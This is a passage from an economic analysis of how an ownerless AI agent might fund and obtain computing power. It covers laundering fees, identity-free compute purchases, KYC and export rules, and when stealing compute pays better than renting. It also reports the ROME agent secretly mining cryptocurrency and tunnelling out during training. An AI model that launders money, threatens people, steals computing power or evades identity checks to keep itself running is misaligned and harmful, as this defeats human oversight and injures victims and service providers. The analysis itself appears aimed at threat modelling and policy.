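Ferwerda suggests that drug money might need four laundering steps at 7% each, whereas the cybercrime fee might already cover a complete cycle. Four steps would take 25.2% of the original money, since each fee applies to what is left after the previous one. In that case, laundering drug money would cost about as much as laundering cybercrime money.

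The four steps are hypothetical, and the error could be in the opposite direction. If the 26% covered only one step and cybercriminals needed a second at the same rate, they would lose 45% in total. The court data therefore can't show whether cybercrime money costs more to launder.

Money laundering has no standard number of steps. Textbooks describe three stages: placement puts cash into the financial system, layering moves it around to hide its source, and integration returns it to the legal economy. But Ferwerda cites a study of 31 British investigations in which only one had evidence of all three stages and 21 had evidence of none. The model fits online crime especially badly because the money is often in a bank from the start. A victim of investment fraud knows which account received the payment, so launderers may withdraw the money as cash to break the trail, whereas a drug dealer needs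 to get cash into the financial system.

A launderer's fee can also be much smaller than the criminal's total cost. Suppose a criminal pays a launderer 7% of $100 to set up a laundromat, then declares the remaining $93 as the laundromat's profit. After US federal corporate tax of 21%, $73.47 is left. The criminal has lost 26.5% before paying rent or wages, but a list of launderers' fees would show only the 7%.

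### Why launderers can charge so much

Ferwerda argues that beyond a certain amount, criminal money is almost worthless to its owner, because spending it on anything valuable attracts attention. Someone with $1 million they can barely use gains by paying 30% to be able to spend the rest. Demand for laundering is therefore inelastic, meaning that a price increase drives away few customers.

Customers also struggle to compare prices, because asking strangers about laundering risks alerting the police. In the 1980s the Medellín cartel had trouble finding launderers and ended up using undercover US agents. Launderers tend to specialise in the proceeds of particular crimes, which narrows the choice further. A criminal who knows of only one suitable launderer faces a local monopoly, even if competitors exist elsewhere. Ferwerda expects prices for the same service to vary more than in a legal market,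 although there is little evidence on this.

Trust may matter more than price, because the customer hands over the money and has no court to turn to if it doesn't come back. The launderer doesn't know how closely the police are watching the money. In the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, bad cars fill the market because buyers can't judge quality. Ferwerda thinks laundering is different because a launderer who does a poor job may be caught too. That risk is a good reason to hide the money well, but not to give it back. To keep launderers from stealing the money, criminals stay with ones they trust, threaten them, or use what they know about a launderer who has a respectable job to lose.

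Competition is stronger for single steps of money laundering than for complete cycles. Ferwerda sees signs of it among underground bankers, who move money between countries without a licence, and among websites that make cryptocurrency harder to trace, but there are no such signs for complete cycles. An agent that needs only one step would therefore buy in the more competitive part of the market.

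*The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) describes how cybercriminals built a large industry of specialists despite intense distrust of one another. Ferwerda also thinks successful enforcement may raise the price of laundering without reducing the amount laundered, because criminals still need the service. This is close to the tax view of identity checks, but Ferwerda adds that researchers don't know whether decades of stricter rules have raised the price.

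### What particular services cost

The lowest published price for laundering money is 0.5% to 2%, from a US indictment about Chinese-run money exchanges that served drug cartels. It puts the price of older methods at 5% to 10% or more. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the indictment in *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks*.

These networks can charge criminals so little because they have a second group of customers. According to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, Chinese nationals who want more dollars than China's currency controls allow pay the networks high fees to get them. Suppose a broker gives a cartel $98 for $100 in cash, then sells the cash for $106 worth of Chinese currency. The broker earns $8, of which the cartel pays $2.

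Some networks also insure their customers, paying out even if police seize the cash or someone steals it, according to Treasury reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026). This makes the low fee an even better deal. If an uninsured launderer charged 7% and the money had a 5% chance of being lost, the customer's expected cost would be almost 12%.

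The indictment describes the fee as covering the whole laundering cycle, but the cartel gets its money in Mexico without a legal explanation for it, so the service is probably a single step in Ferwerda's terms. An agent might not get the same price, because these brokers mainly want large amounts of dollars inside the US. The U.S. Treasury reports that the brokers increasingly launder money from fraud through wire transfers and cryptocurrency, but it doesn't say what they charge for this.

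Prices for tainted cryptocurrency are more relevant to an agent with a wallet. In January 2026, Chainalysis published a study (reprinted in Asia Times) of Chinese-language services that openly sell cryptocurrency from hacks and scams. Buyers sometimes pay 10% to 20% less than the standard rate because the authorities may seize the money or prosecute them.

*Detection of Crowdsourcing Cryptocurrency Laundering via Multi-Task Collaboration* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade in Tether's USDT. The organisers recruit people to buy dirty tokens at a discount with clean money. The recruits are usually ordinary people who can pass a cryptocurrency exchange's KYC check. The original thief probably gives up at least this discount, because any vendor between the thief and the buyer also wants a share.

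These services have plenty of capacity. Chainalysis found that they took 236 days to process their first $1 billion, and that by late 2025 they cleared transfers above $10,000 in an average of 1.6 minutes. Estimates of the wider market's size differ. Chainalysis counted $16.1 billion passing through Chinese-language networks in 2025, while TRM Labs put the figure at over $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory*. A small agent's income would be negligible compared with either estimate.

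To move money through a bank, criminals need someone with an account. This can be a money mule, a person who receives criminal money and passes it on, knowingly or not. Custers, Oerlemans and Pool (2020), in *Laundering the Profits of Ransomware*, give a typical mule's fee as about 5%, based on reports from 2014 and 2015. They add that banks usually identify and close a mule's account within a week.

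Two newer cases in the U.S. Treasury's assessment involve fees far above the 7% median for fraud, though two cases can't establish a going rate. A Maryland man usually charged 20% or more to receive money from victims of romance and investment scams and send it abroad. In the other case, five people in the US collected payments for Nigerian criminals who blackmailed boys and young men with sexual images. The five kept about 20%, converted the rest to bitcoin and sent it to a middleman in Nigeria, who took another share. If the middleman kept 10% of that, the blackmailers lost about 28% in all.

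A mixer is a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency to hide which coins came from whom. Custers and colleagues put its typical fee at 3%, citing a 2013 study. The true cost may be higher because, as Ferwerda notes, some of these sites are scams. If one in ten kept everything it received, a 3% fee would become an expected loss of almost 13%. Mixers received only about 2% of the cryptocurrency that criminals laundered in 2023 ($504 million of $22.2 billion), according to Chainalysis figures in *zkMixer* (2025).

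Laundering payments from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, once cost far more. *The business behind a cashout service for cybercriminals* (Paganini, 2013) describes a service that kept more than half of each ransom. Victims at that time often paid with prepaid vouchers, which took a chain of helpers to turn into cash. Most ransomware criminals now demand cryptocurrency, so the old price has little bearing on an agent today, but it suggests that the form of the money can greatly affect the fee. The U.S. Treasury's assessment describes ransomware criminals using mixers and swapping one cryptocurrency for another but gives no price for either, so the mixing fee is the nearest guide.

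| Service | Price | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-run exchanges, drug cash | 0.5% to 2% | Probably one step, sometimes with insurance | Paul, Weiss |
| Mixing | About 3% | Breaking the trail of cryptocurrency | Custers and colleagues |
| Money mule, older estimate | About 5% | Use of a bank account | Custers and colleagues |
| Professional launderers, all US cases | 8% (median) | A mixture of steps and complete cycles | Nazzari and Favarin |
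| Sale of tainted cryptocurrency | 10% to 20% | Exchange for other money | Asia Times |
| Receiving scam or blackmail payments | About 20% or more | Collecting the money and sending it on | U.S. Treasury |
| Professional launderers, US cybercrime cases | 26% (median) | Unclear | Nazzari and Favarin |
| Ransomware vouchers, 2013 | Over 50% | Turning vouchers into money | Paganini |

### An agent that only wants computing power

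None of these prices comes from a case with an AI agent as the customer, so applying them to agents requires inference. The biggest difference is what the customer buys. A drug trafficker may want a house, and the estate agent, the bank and the tax office may all ask where the money came from. An AI agent mostly needs computing power, which requires only a seller who accepts its money.

Criminals often skip laundering when they buy ordinary things. Ferwerda notes that spending criminal money in a supermarket raises no suspicion. Berry and Gundur (2024), in *Financial Risk Management Strategies of Illicit SMEs*, argue that offenders in the drug trade spend a significant share of their proceeds on everyday cash purchases and launder more deliberately only above certain amounts. Ransomware criminals can likewise spend bitcoin directly on things such as web hosting, according to Custers and colleagues.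 RUSI's *From Money Mules to Chain-Hopping* describes a market in criminal services that runs mainly on cryptocurrency.

Haak (2025), in *To Launder or Not to Launder*, builds a mathematical model of this choice, which takes account of what dirty money is worth if its owner spends it directly. In a simplified version, let v be the value of spending a dirty dollar as it is, compared with a clean one, and let f be the total cost of laundering as a share of the money. Laundering pays only if

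1 − f > v

Dirty money may be nearly worthless to a trafficker who wants a house, so even a 50% laundering fee is worth paying. An agent whose supplier accepts tainted stablecoin at face value has no reason to pay for laundering. If that supplier charged 20% more than the ordinary price, a dirty dollar would buy about 83 cents' worth of computing, and the agent would pay for laundering only if it cost less than about 17% and gave access to ordinary prices. Because the agent can spend dirty money directly, its demand for laundering is more elastic than the trafficker's, and a launderer with a local monopoly would have less power over it.

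Direct spending works only if the money is already in a form the supplier accepts. An agent that stole from a bank account would need at least one step to turn the money into stablecoin. If that step cost 20%, as in the U.S. Treasury's examples, it alone would exceed the less profitable agent's 16% margin. Stolen stablecoin might need no conversion, but Tether could freeze it, and a supplier that screens payments could refuse it.

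The one-step argument is strongest for agents that spend little. A customer who spends $168 a week on servers looks like thousands of small developers. One who spends $1 million a month may have to explain where the money came from, as a house buyer would, and might then need a complete laundering cycle with a company and human owners behind it.

### An agent that cannot go to prison

Criminals can avoid paying a professional's fee by laundering the money themselves. Most laundering cases that reach the authorities are of this kind, according to Ferwerda, although professional launderers may be harder to catch. But if the police trace the laundering back to the original crime, the criminal may face punishment for both. Professionals can charge for taking on part of that risk.

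An agent does not face prison, so it has less reason than a person to pay someone else to take the risk. Laundering its own money would also let it keep control of the funds. It could carry out some cryptocurrency steps itself, and the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models handled cryptocurrency well. If self-laundering is cheaper and safer for agents than for people, the most that launderers can charge should be lower for agents. This follows from Ferwerda's account of the market, but nobody has tested it.

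The agent loses its advantage when a human has to take part. A mule, a lawyer or the director of a front company can still go to prison, and will want payment for that risk whoever the customer is. Criminals who launder their own money can do the work of licensed professionals only if they hold a licence, which an ownerless agent could not obtain. The agent would probably save most on steps that happen entirely on a blockchain, but these are already among the cheapest, so the saving may be small.

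The agent could still lose the money it needs to keep running if an attempt fails, and investigators who follow the money might find its servers.

### A launderer who keeps the money

A launderer might keep an agent's money. The agent couldn't sue, but neither could a human criminal, because no court will enforce a laundering agreement. Lacking legal identity therefore adds little to this problem for illicit income. Human criminals can, however, use threats to make a launderer pay. Ferwerda describes customers who might threaten a notary's family or property, and a drug trafficking organisation that forced legitimate businesses to launder its money by threatening the owners.

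An agent can't physically confront a launderer who keeps its money. It could threaten to expose a launderer with a respectable job, as human customers do, and it might have less to fear from the police than they do. But exposing the launderer could lead investigators to the agent and wouldn't bring the money back. An anonymous launderer would have little reason to take the threat seriously.

The promise of future business is another way to keep a launderer honest. Suppose an agent sends the same amount each time, the launderer earns a fee of f on each transfer, and after each transfer there is a probability d that the agent will return with another. A launderer who always pays out can expect to earn f / (1 − d) times the amount of one transfer. A launderer who steals gets the whole amount once and loses the customer. Honesty therefore pays only if

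f ≥ 1 − d

At the median fee of 8%, honesty is worthwhile for the launderer only if the agent has at least a 92% chance of returning each time. If the launderer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent will run out of money or be shut down before the next transfer, the fee must be at least 20%. The model leaves out threats, reputation and the launderer's other costs, but it shows why a short-lived agent might have to pay more than an established criminal for the same service, and why Ferwerda expects laundering relationships to last.

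An agent that has not dealt repeatedly with a launderer can rely partly on the launderer's reputation with other customers. Chainalysis describes online marketplaces that hold payments in escrow and let customers rate vendors. Software could read these ratings as easily as a person could, though vendors can fake them. The marketplaces are also unstable. After a messaging service removed some of one large marketplace's accounts, its vendors carried on or moved to other marketplaces.

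If an agent can't prevent a launderer from stealing its money, it has to treat the risk of theft as part of the price. With a fee of f and a probability q that the launderer keeps everything, the expected cost is 1 − (1 − f)(1 − q) of the amount laundered. An 8% fee with a 10% chance of theft therefore costs about 17% on average, more than a 15% fee from a launderer who never steals.

### Lawful income from an unknown owner

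A launderer's main service is making criminal money appear to have a legal origin, so laundering prices apply only to money that comes from crime. An agent paid in stablecoin for writing software doesn't need this service because its money already has a legal origin, even if nobody knows who or what did the work. Its difficulty is that a supplier may want payment by card, or an exchange may want to know who is selling the tokens.

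The agent could avoid conversion by buying from suppliers who take stablecoin. Otherwise it might pay someone with an account to make purchases for it. The people who lent their names to North Korean workers often kept around 10% of the income or less. Like a criminal, the agent could not sue a helper who cheated it. If its earnings are lawful, this is a real disadvantage compared with a human freelancer, who could go to court.

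Chainalysis found informal traders advertising "clean" stablecoin for more than the market rate to buyers who wanted to avoid identity checks. An agent with lawful earnings could in principle supply these buyers. But Chainalysis traced many supposedly clean funds to known laundering services, and an agent that dealt with these traders could receive criminal money in return. Its next supplier or stablecoin issuer might then treat it as a launderer.

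The same could happen if an ordinary customer paid with stolen tokens. A person could show an exchange invoices, contracts and a passport. An agent could show the invoices and a public record of its payments, which is better evidence than most thieves have, but it could not attach a legal name to them.

The prices above suggest rough ranges for an agent's conversion fee, depending on where its money came from and what its supplier accepts:

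| Income | What the supplier accepts | Rough conversion fee |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful stablecoin | Stablecoin | None |
| Lawful stablecoin | Cards only | Up to about 10%, if a helper charges what people charged North Korean workers |
| Stolen stablecoin | Stablecoin, without screening payments | None, unless the issuer freezes it |
| Stolen stablecoin | Only money with no trace of theft | 10% to 20% |
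| Stolen bank money | Stablecoin | About 20% |
| Any criminal income | Only money with an apparent legal origin | About 25% or more |

The 10% in the second row comes from people who lent their names for jobs, not from people who converted cryptocurrency. The last row relies on Ferwerda's hypothetical four steps and a few cybercrime cases. None of the ranges includes theft by the helper or launderer.

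## What computing power costs a buyer with no identity

An ownerless agent with money that sellers will accept still has to buy computing power. It can pay a provider for each request to a model, or run a model itself on processors it rents or owns.

### Requests, rentals and ownership

A provider that sells access by the request runs the model itself and charges for the text going in and out. Most providers will open an account for anyone with an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and the buyer is identified mainly through the card. An agent can avoid the card by using a reseller that takes stablecoin or by paying for each request through x402. For some models, a card isn't enough. METR (2026), in an account of two attacks on its own systems, mentions models with KYC or usage restrictions.

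An agent that rents processors can run any model it has downloaded. Large cloud companies typically ask for a payment card and a phone number, give new customers little or no access to GPUs, and review requests for more. Smaller rental firms and marketplaces where people rent out spare machines often let a customer load a balance and start within minutes. Renting hundreds of GPUs for several months usually requires a negotiated contract, which a legal person must sign.

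A shop may sell a graphics card for cash without asking who the buyer is. But an agent cannot collect the card, plug it in or pay an electricity company, and a data centre that rents out space for machines will want a contract. The agent would therefore need a facilitator to look after its hardware. Chapman's charge of about $72 a month for each stolen identity, which often included keeping a laptop running, would add about 10 cents an hour to the cost of a machine that runs continuously. The larger costs are the purchase price, which the agent has to save up first, and the potential loss of the machine if the facilitator sells it.

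### What the same processor costs from different sellers

Prices for the same processor differ widely between sellers even when every customer shows identification. The table gives approximate 2025 list prices for renting one H100 by the hour with no long-term commitment. Rental prices change quickly, so the gaps between sellers are a better guide to late 2026 than the prices.

| Type of seller | Approximate price per hour, 2025 | What a small customer usually provides |
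|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | $7 or more | Card, phone number and approval for GPU use |
| Smaller rental firm | $2 to $3 | Email address, and a card or prepaid balance |
| Marketplace for spare machines | $1.50 to $2.50 | Email address and prepaid balance |

Some sellers in the two cheaper groups take cryptocurrency, though a few of these still check identity. An agent that paid one of them $3 an hour would spend 57% less than a customer of a large cloud company. But a customer with identification could also have gone to a cheaper seller, so the agent's compute premium is measured against the best price open to that customer. If that price was $2, the premium is 50%.

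The cheapest offers may also be lower in quality. A machine in somebody's spare room may go offline without warning, and its owner may be able to read what the customer stores on it. A business with confidential data has good reason to pay more for a large cloud provider. An agent whose main goal is to keep running might accept the cheaper machine, unless it would lose customers when the machine went offline.

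### Why a small buyer may pay nothing extra

Sellers of computing power want to know who their customers are mainly because customers might not pay or might cause trouble. Payment in advance with stablecoin removes the risk of nonpayment and saves the seller the cost of taking cards. At Stripe's standard US rate, that cost is 44.5 cents (8.9%) on a $5 payment and $3.20 (3.2%) on a $100 payment. If customers dispute 1% of $100 orders and the seller loses $105 on each disputed order, as in the earlier example of a stolen card, disputes add about another dollar per order.

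The seller could therefore give a stablecoin customer a discount of about 4% on a $100 order, or nearly 9% on a $5 one, and earn as much as before. The compute premium would then be negative. Competition may push the seller to pass on the saving, though it doesn't have to.

The risk of abuse is harder to price. A customer might use a rented server to send spam or attack other computers, leaving the seller to deal with the complaints. The seller can close an anonymous customer's account but cannot easily stop that customer from opening another. A server that only runs a model is unlikely to draw many complaints, so this risk should add less to its price than to the price of a server used to send email.

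Some hosting companies serve customers who expect to draw complaints, and ignore those complaints. Dutch police seized the servers of one such company, MaxiDed, in 2018. Arman Noroozian and colleagues later studied its records and found that it offered servers from many ordinary hosting companies and made very thin profits. This suggests that competition limited what MaxiDed could charge for ignoring complaints. It dealt mostly in ordinary servers, though, so the same may not hold for GPUs, which are scarcer and more expensive to lose.

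### How facilitators limit the premium

An agent that cannot find a seller willing to serve it anonymously can send a facilitator to buy. This option also limits what anonymous sellers can charge, because an agent facing a very high price would use a facilitator instead. Suppose a facilitator keeps a share f of the money and passes the rest to an ordinary seller, and there is a probability q that the facilitator keeps everything. The agent should then refuse to pay an anonymous seller a premium above

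1 / ((1 − f) × (1 − q)) − 1

With a 10% share, the limit is 11% if there is no risk of theft and 23% if there is a 10% risk. The earlier agent with $200 of weekly revenue can pay at most 19%, so it could afford an honest facilitator but not one with a 10% risk of stealing.

The 10% is roughly what people charged for lending their names to North Korean workers. Someone renting servers for an agent could charge more, since they would be responsible for whatever the agent did on them.

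### What changes as orders grow

Larger customers usually get discounts for committing to months or years of use. Suppose a GPU costs $1 an hour with no commitment and 60 cents with a one-year contract. An ownerless agent cannot sign the contract, so it pays 67% more than a company that does, even though the seller charges every customer without a contract the same price.

The agent could offer to pay for the whole year in advance, which would cost about $505,000 for the 96 GPUs in Greenblatt's larger estimate. If the seller went out of business or stopped supplying the GPUs, the agent would lose the money and could not sue.

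A seller will also want to know who is reserving a tenth of its machines. The cheaper marketplaces have many small suppliers, so an agent that needs closely connected servers may find few suitable suppliers there.

Chinese AI companies offer some evidence on large buyers whom sellers are supposed to refuse. They have legal identity, but US export rules stop them from buying the most advanced Nvidia chips. Many have instead rented these chips abroad. Megaspeed International was in effect a very large facilitator. It built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

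That route was already narrowing before the US changed its rules in November 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. The rise suggests that barred buyers pay more as their alternatives disappear. Calculating the compute premium would also require the legal price of an identical rack.

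An ownerless agent would be in a weaker position than these companies, which can sign contracts with intermediaries and offer them years of business. It would also need far less computing power. The table below gives rough estimates based on the arithmetic above. No study has measured these premiums directly.

| Purchase | Estimated compute premium | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few dollars of model requests | −9% to 11% | Savings on card fees, or a facilitator's share |
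| One GPU, about $168 a week | −4% to 23% | Sellers that accept prepayment, or a facilitator who may steal |
| 64 to 96 GPUs for a year | 23% to 67% | Lost discounts, or a facilitator willing to sign a contract |
| Many hundreds of GPUs | Possibly unavailable | Review by sellers, and export rules |

The upper figure in the third row depends on the assumed 40% discount. A facilitator who signed a year's contract would be liable for the whole amount and might charge much more than 10%, so the true premium could be higher.

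### Whom US rules make sellers identify

The US government has proposed identity checks for cloud customers in general, but its rules in force concern advanced chips and a few countries. The Department of Commerce's general proposal, published in January 2024, would require US sellers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing, storage and networks) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Their foreign resellers would have to do the same, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Sellers would also have to report when foreign customers use their services to train large AI models.

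This proposal would cover small rentals, because its definition of the service includes even free trials. American customers would be exempt from full verification, but a seller would have to ask every customer for some information to find out who is American. An ownerless agent could not show that it was an American person or company, so a cautious seller would probably refuse it.

Industry objected to how much the proposal covered. It would reach services that speed up websites, relay traffic or look up web addresses (Slack, Duffy and colleagues, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, argued in April 2024 that the definition lacked a "coherent and rational scope" and that sellers could not tell what an adequate identity check would involve (i2Coalition, 2024). As of March 2025, more than a year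 after publication, the rule was still only a proposal, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports for the Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power remotely was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that a data centre could therefore rent chips to customers abroad even if shipping the chips to their country required a licence. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

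In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for sending certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. BIS requires the company receiving the chips to run KYC checks that keep unauthorised people from using them remotely. The licence applicant also has to list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. These conditions cover only chips sold under such licences.

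The rule of 19 November 2026 goes further. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Data centres and chip exporters must check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A data centre that already serves such companies above the limit has 90 days to get a licence.

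The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for arithmetic precision. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. Computing power sold through a reseller also counts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between connected sites.

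An ownerless agent would rarely come near this limit. If the 96 GPUs in Greenblatt's estimate were H100s, they would use about an eighth of it. Renting 750 H100s, which is about the limit, would cost $18,000 a day at a dollar per GPU-hour. That is 27 times Ling and colleagues' lower bound for all genuine x402 trade on Base. The rule also concerns companies headquartered in particular places, and software without legal identity has no headquarters.

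The rule could still affect agents indirectly. If the limit applies to all of a data centre's restricted customers combined, an operator near the limit has reason to check who its small customers are. It may refuse customers who cannot show identification, because any of them could be a front for a Chinese company. An operator with fewer than 750 H100s in total and no links to other sites has no such reason to check, because it cannot exceed the limit whoever its customers are.

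### Rules in Asia and Europe

India regulates small rentals much more strictly. In April 2022, its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, told data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual private servers to record each customer's validated name, address and contact details and keep the records for at least five years. The directions also cover virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's internet traffic through another server. They set no minimum purchase, so they apply even to a customer who spends a few dollars.

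China's Cybersecurity Law requires people to give their real identity to get network access, register a web domain or publish online, and Chinese cloud companies commonly verify every customer. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems, and it doesn't require firms that rent out processors to identify customers. The EU does require domain registrars to verify registration details, so an agent might face an identity check when buying a domain but not when renting a server.

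| Rule | Whom sellers must identify | Does it cover small rentals? |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal, January 2024 | Foreign customers of US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Yes, if it became final |
| US chip licences for China, January 2026 | Remote users of the licensed chips, with a list of those linked to eight places | Probably, but only on those chips |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Companies based or ultimately owned in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo | Rarely, because of the 12 million limit |
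| India's directions, 2022 | Every customer | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, when renting out processors | No |

### Stolen computing power

An agent could also steal computing power. It would then not need to convert money, buy an account or pay a premium for compute. But stolen access ends when the owner notices.

In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available AI models and used it for three weeks. They used about $600,000 in credits, or $200,000 a week, which would pay for about 1,200 agents running continuously at a dollar an hour. The model developer had given METR the credits free, so the figure is their commercial value rather than a cash loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR attributes the theft to outside attackers and doesn't suggest that an AI agent planned it.

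METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests of AI models use a lot of computing power. Its staff were used to odd errors and heavy traffic, the key had no spending limit, and no bill arrived. A small company that pays for its own requests would probably notice $200,000 of extra spending within days, but it might take much longer to notice an agent that used $168 of computing power a week, less than a thousandth of what METR's attackers used.

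Theft on this scale may have encouraged more attempts. In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it again, apparently for money and possibly to access leading models. They used AI agents heavily to search for weaknesses. As far as METR could tell, they obtained no private data. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and monitors its keys for unusual use.

An AI agent called ROME misused computing power in a different way. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that it tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. It also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an AI-generated summary, adds that the mining diverted GPUs from their proper work.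 The activity set off security alarms, and the researchers tightened the agent's restrictions.

Mining cryptocurrency earns money from computing power, but an ownerless agent mostly needs a way to buy computing power. Mining is also a poor use of a stolen GPU. If it earned more than the rent on a GPU, people would rent GPUs to mine until the profit disappeared, so an agent with work to sell would usually gain more by running itself on the stolen machine. Mining would help only if the agent could find no customers or needed cryptocurrency for something it could not steal.

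Whether theft pays better than renting depends on how much of the time the agent can keep running. Suppose an agent earns R a week when it runs all the time and would pay C for computing at ordinary prices. If it relies on theft, it pays nothing for computing but runs only a fraction u of the time, because owners keep cutting it off. Ignoring the cost of finding new victims, theft leaves it with more money if

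u > 1 − C / R

The agent with $200 of revenue and $168 of computing costs would do better by stealing computing power if it could run more than 16% of the time. The agent with $2,000 of revenue would have to run almost 92% of the time for theft to pay off. Theft is therefore most attractive to agents that barely cover their costs, while a highly profitable agent loses more from interruptions than it saves on rent. The formula leaves out customers who go elsewhere after an interruption and the chance that investigators trace the theft and shut the agent down permanently.

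### What tighter rules would do to the premium

If every country required identity checks for even the smallest rental, agents would have to use facilitators, rent from sellers that broke the law, or steal computing power. The compute premium for a single GPU would rise from near zero towards the 11% to 23% that a facilitator might cost. It would go higher only if facilitators became more expensive. For example, if prosecutions pushed their share up to 25% and the risk of theft stayed at 10%, the premium could reach 48%. The agent with $200 of weekly revenue could then no longer cover its computing, but the agent with $2,000 would still keep almost $1,750 a week after paying for it.

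Higher premiums would also make theft more attractive, mainly to the same weak agents. At a premium of 11%, the less profitable agent would gain from theft even if it could run only 7% of the time. An agent that failed to steal enough would shut down, so the effect of a stricter rule depends partly on how well other customers protect their accounts. Spending limits and alerts would make the rule more effective by shortening the time a thief can run.

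Rules in one country can also lead sellers to move elsewhere. After India's directions, several VPN companies removed their servers from the country to avoid keeping the required records, but continued to serve Indian customers from abroad. GPU sellers would find moving harder because their machines are expensive and need a lot of power, but an agent can rent machines in almost any country with a good internet connection.

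The November 2026 rule shows that governments can quickly disrupt large purchases. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by 5 December, just over two weeks after the rule took effect. According to the same firm's data, restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China despite earlier controls. Data centres that lose Chinese customers will look for others, which could make small rentals cheaper for everyone, including an agent that cannot prove its identity.

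## How much these costs shrink an agent's net margin

An ownerless agent may have to pay several of these costs from the same income. It loses part of that income when an account is closed, pays a conversion fee on what is left, and may then get less computing power for its remaining money than a customer with identification would.

### Building the formula

The earlier agent has $2,000 of weekly revenue (R) and $168 of computing costs at ordinary prices (C). Here C covers everything the agent buys to do its work, including the tools, servers and failed attempts that Qu and colleagues list separately. With no extra costs, the agent would keep R − C, or $1,832 a week.

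Suppose bans, chargebacks and freezes take a share b of the agent's revenue. If b is 5%, $1,900 is left. C stays the same because the agent has usually paid for the computing before it loses the money.

Converting the remaining money incurs a fee, which is a fraction f of the amount converted. An 8% fee on $1,900 leaves $1,748. A compute premium of p then raises the computing bill from C to C(1 + p). A 10% premium raises a $168 bill to $184.80, so the agent keeps $1,563.20.

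The last term, F, is the fixed cost of identities. Replacing a $140 package of accounts every four weeks costs $35 a week, which brings the agent's net income down to $1,528.20. In general, net income is

R(1 − b)(1 − f) − C(1 + p) − F

If F is zero, the agent breaks even when

R / C = (1 + p) / ((1 − b)(1 − f))

This is the break-even ratio. It rises faster than the share of revenue lost, so an agent that loses 37% of its revenue needs 59% more revenue to make up for it. The formula uses averages, so an agent that breaks even by this measure can still run out of money after one bad month if it has no savings.

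### Three cases

The cheapest case is an agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei traced money taken by romance and investment scammers across the Ethereum blockchain and estimated that moving and swapping it cost 0.33%. Their estimate excludes the cost of getting money into or out of an exchange, which this agent would not need to pay. A 1% fee therefore allows some margin for error. An agent that kept two months' income in savings and faced a 1% monthly chance of a freeze would expect to lose 2% of its income to freezes. With these two costs and no compute premium, the break-even ratio is 1.03.

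The second case uses the 8% median fee that Nazzari and Favarin found in US court cases. US Treasury estimates cited by Griffin and Mei were 4% to 12% in 2002 and 10% to 20% in 2007, so 8% is within the earlier range but below the later one. If the agent also loses 5% of its income and pays 10% extra for compute, its income must be 1.26 times the normal price of that compute to break even.

The third case uses the 26% median fee for cybercrime, a 15% loss of income and a 50% compute premium, which makes the ratio 2.38.

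The second and third cases use round numbers for losses and premiums, which can be replaced with the earlier estimates. If platforms close 20% of accounts a month, the estimated loss of income is 10%, or 16% with a 21-day hold on payments. The estimated compute premium for one GPU is 11% with an honest facilitator, or 23% with a 10% risk of theft.

| Case | f | Round b and p | Ratio | Estimated b and p | Ratio |
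|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency only | 1% | 2% and 0% | 1.03 | 2% and 0% | 1.03 |
| Ordinary laundering | 8% | 5% and 10% | 1.26 | 10% and 11% | 1.34 |
| Cybercrime prices | 26% | 15% and 50% | 2.38 | 16% and 23% | 1.98 |

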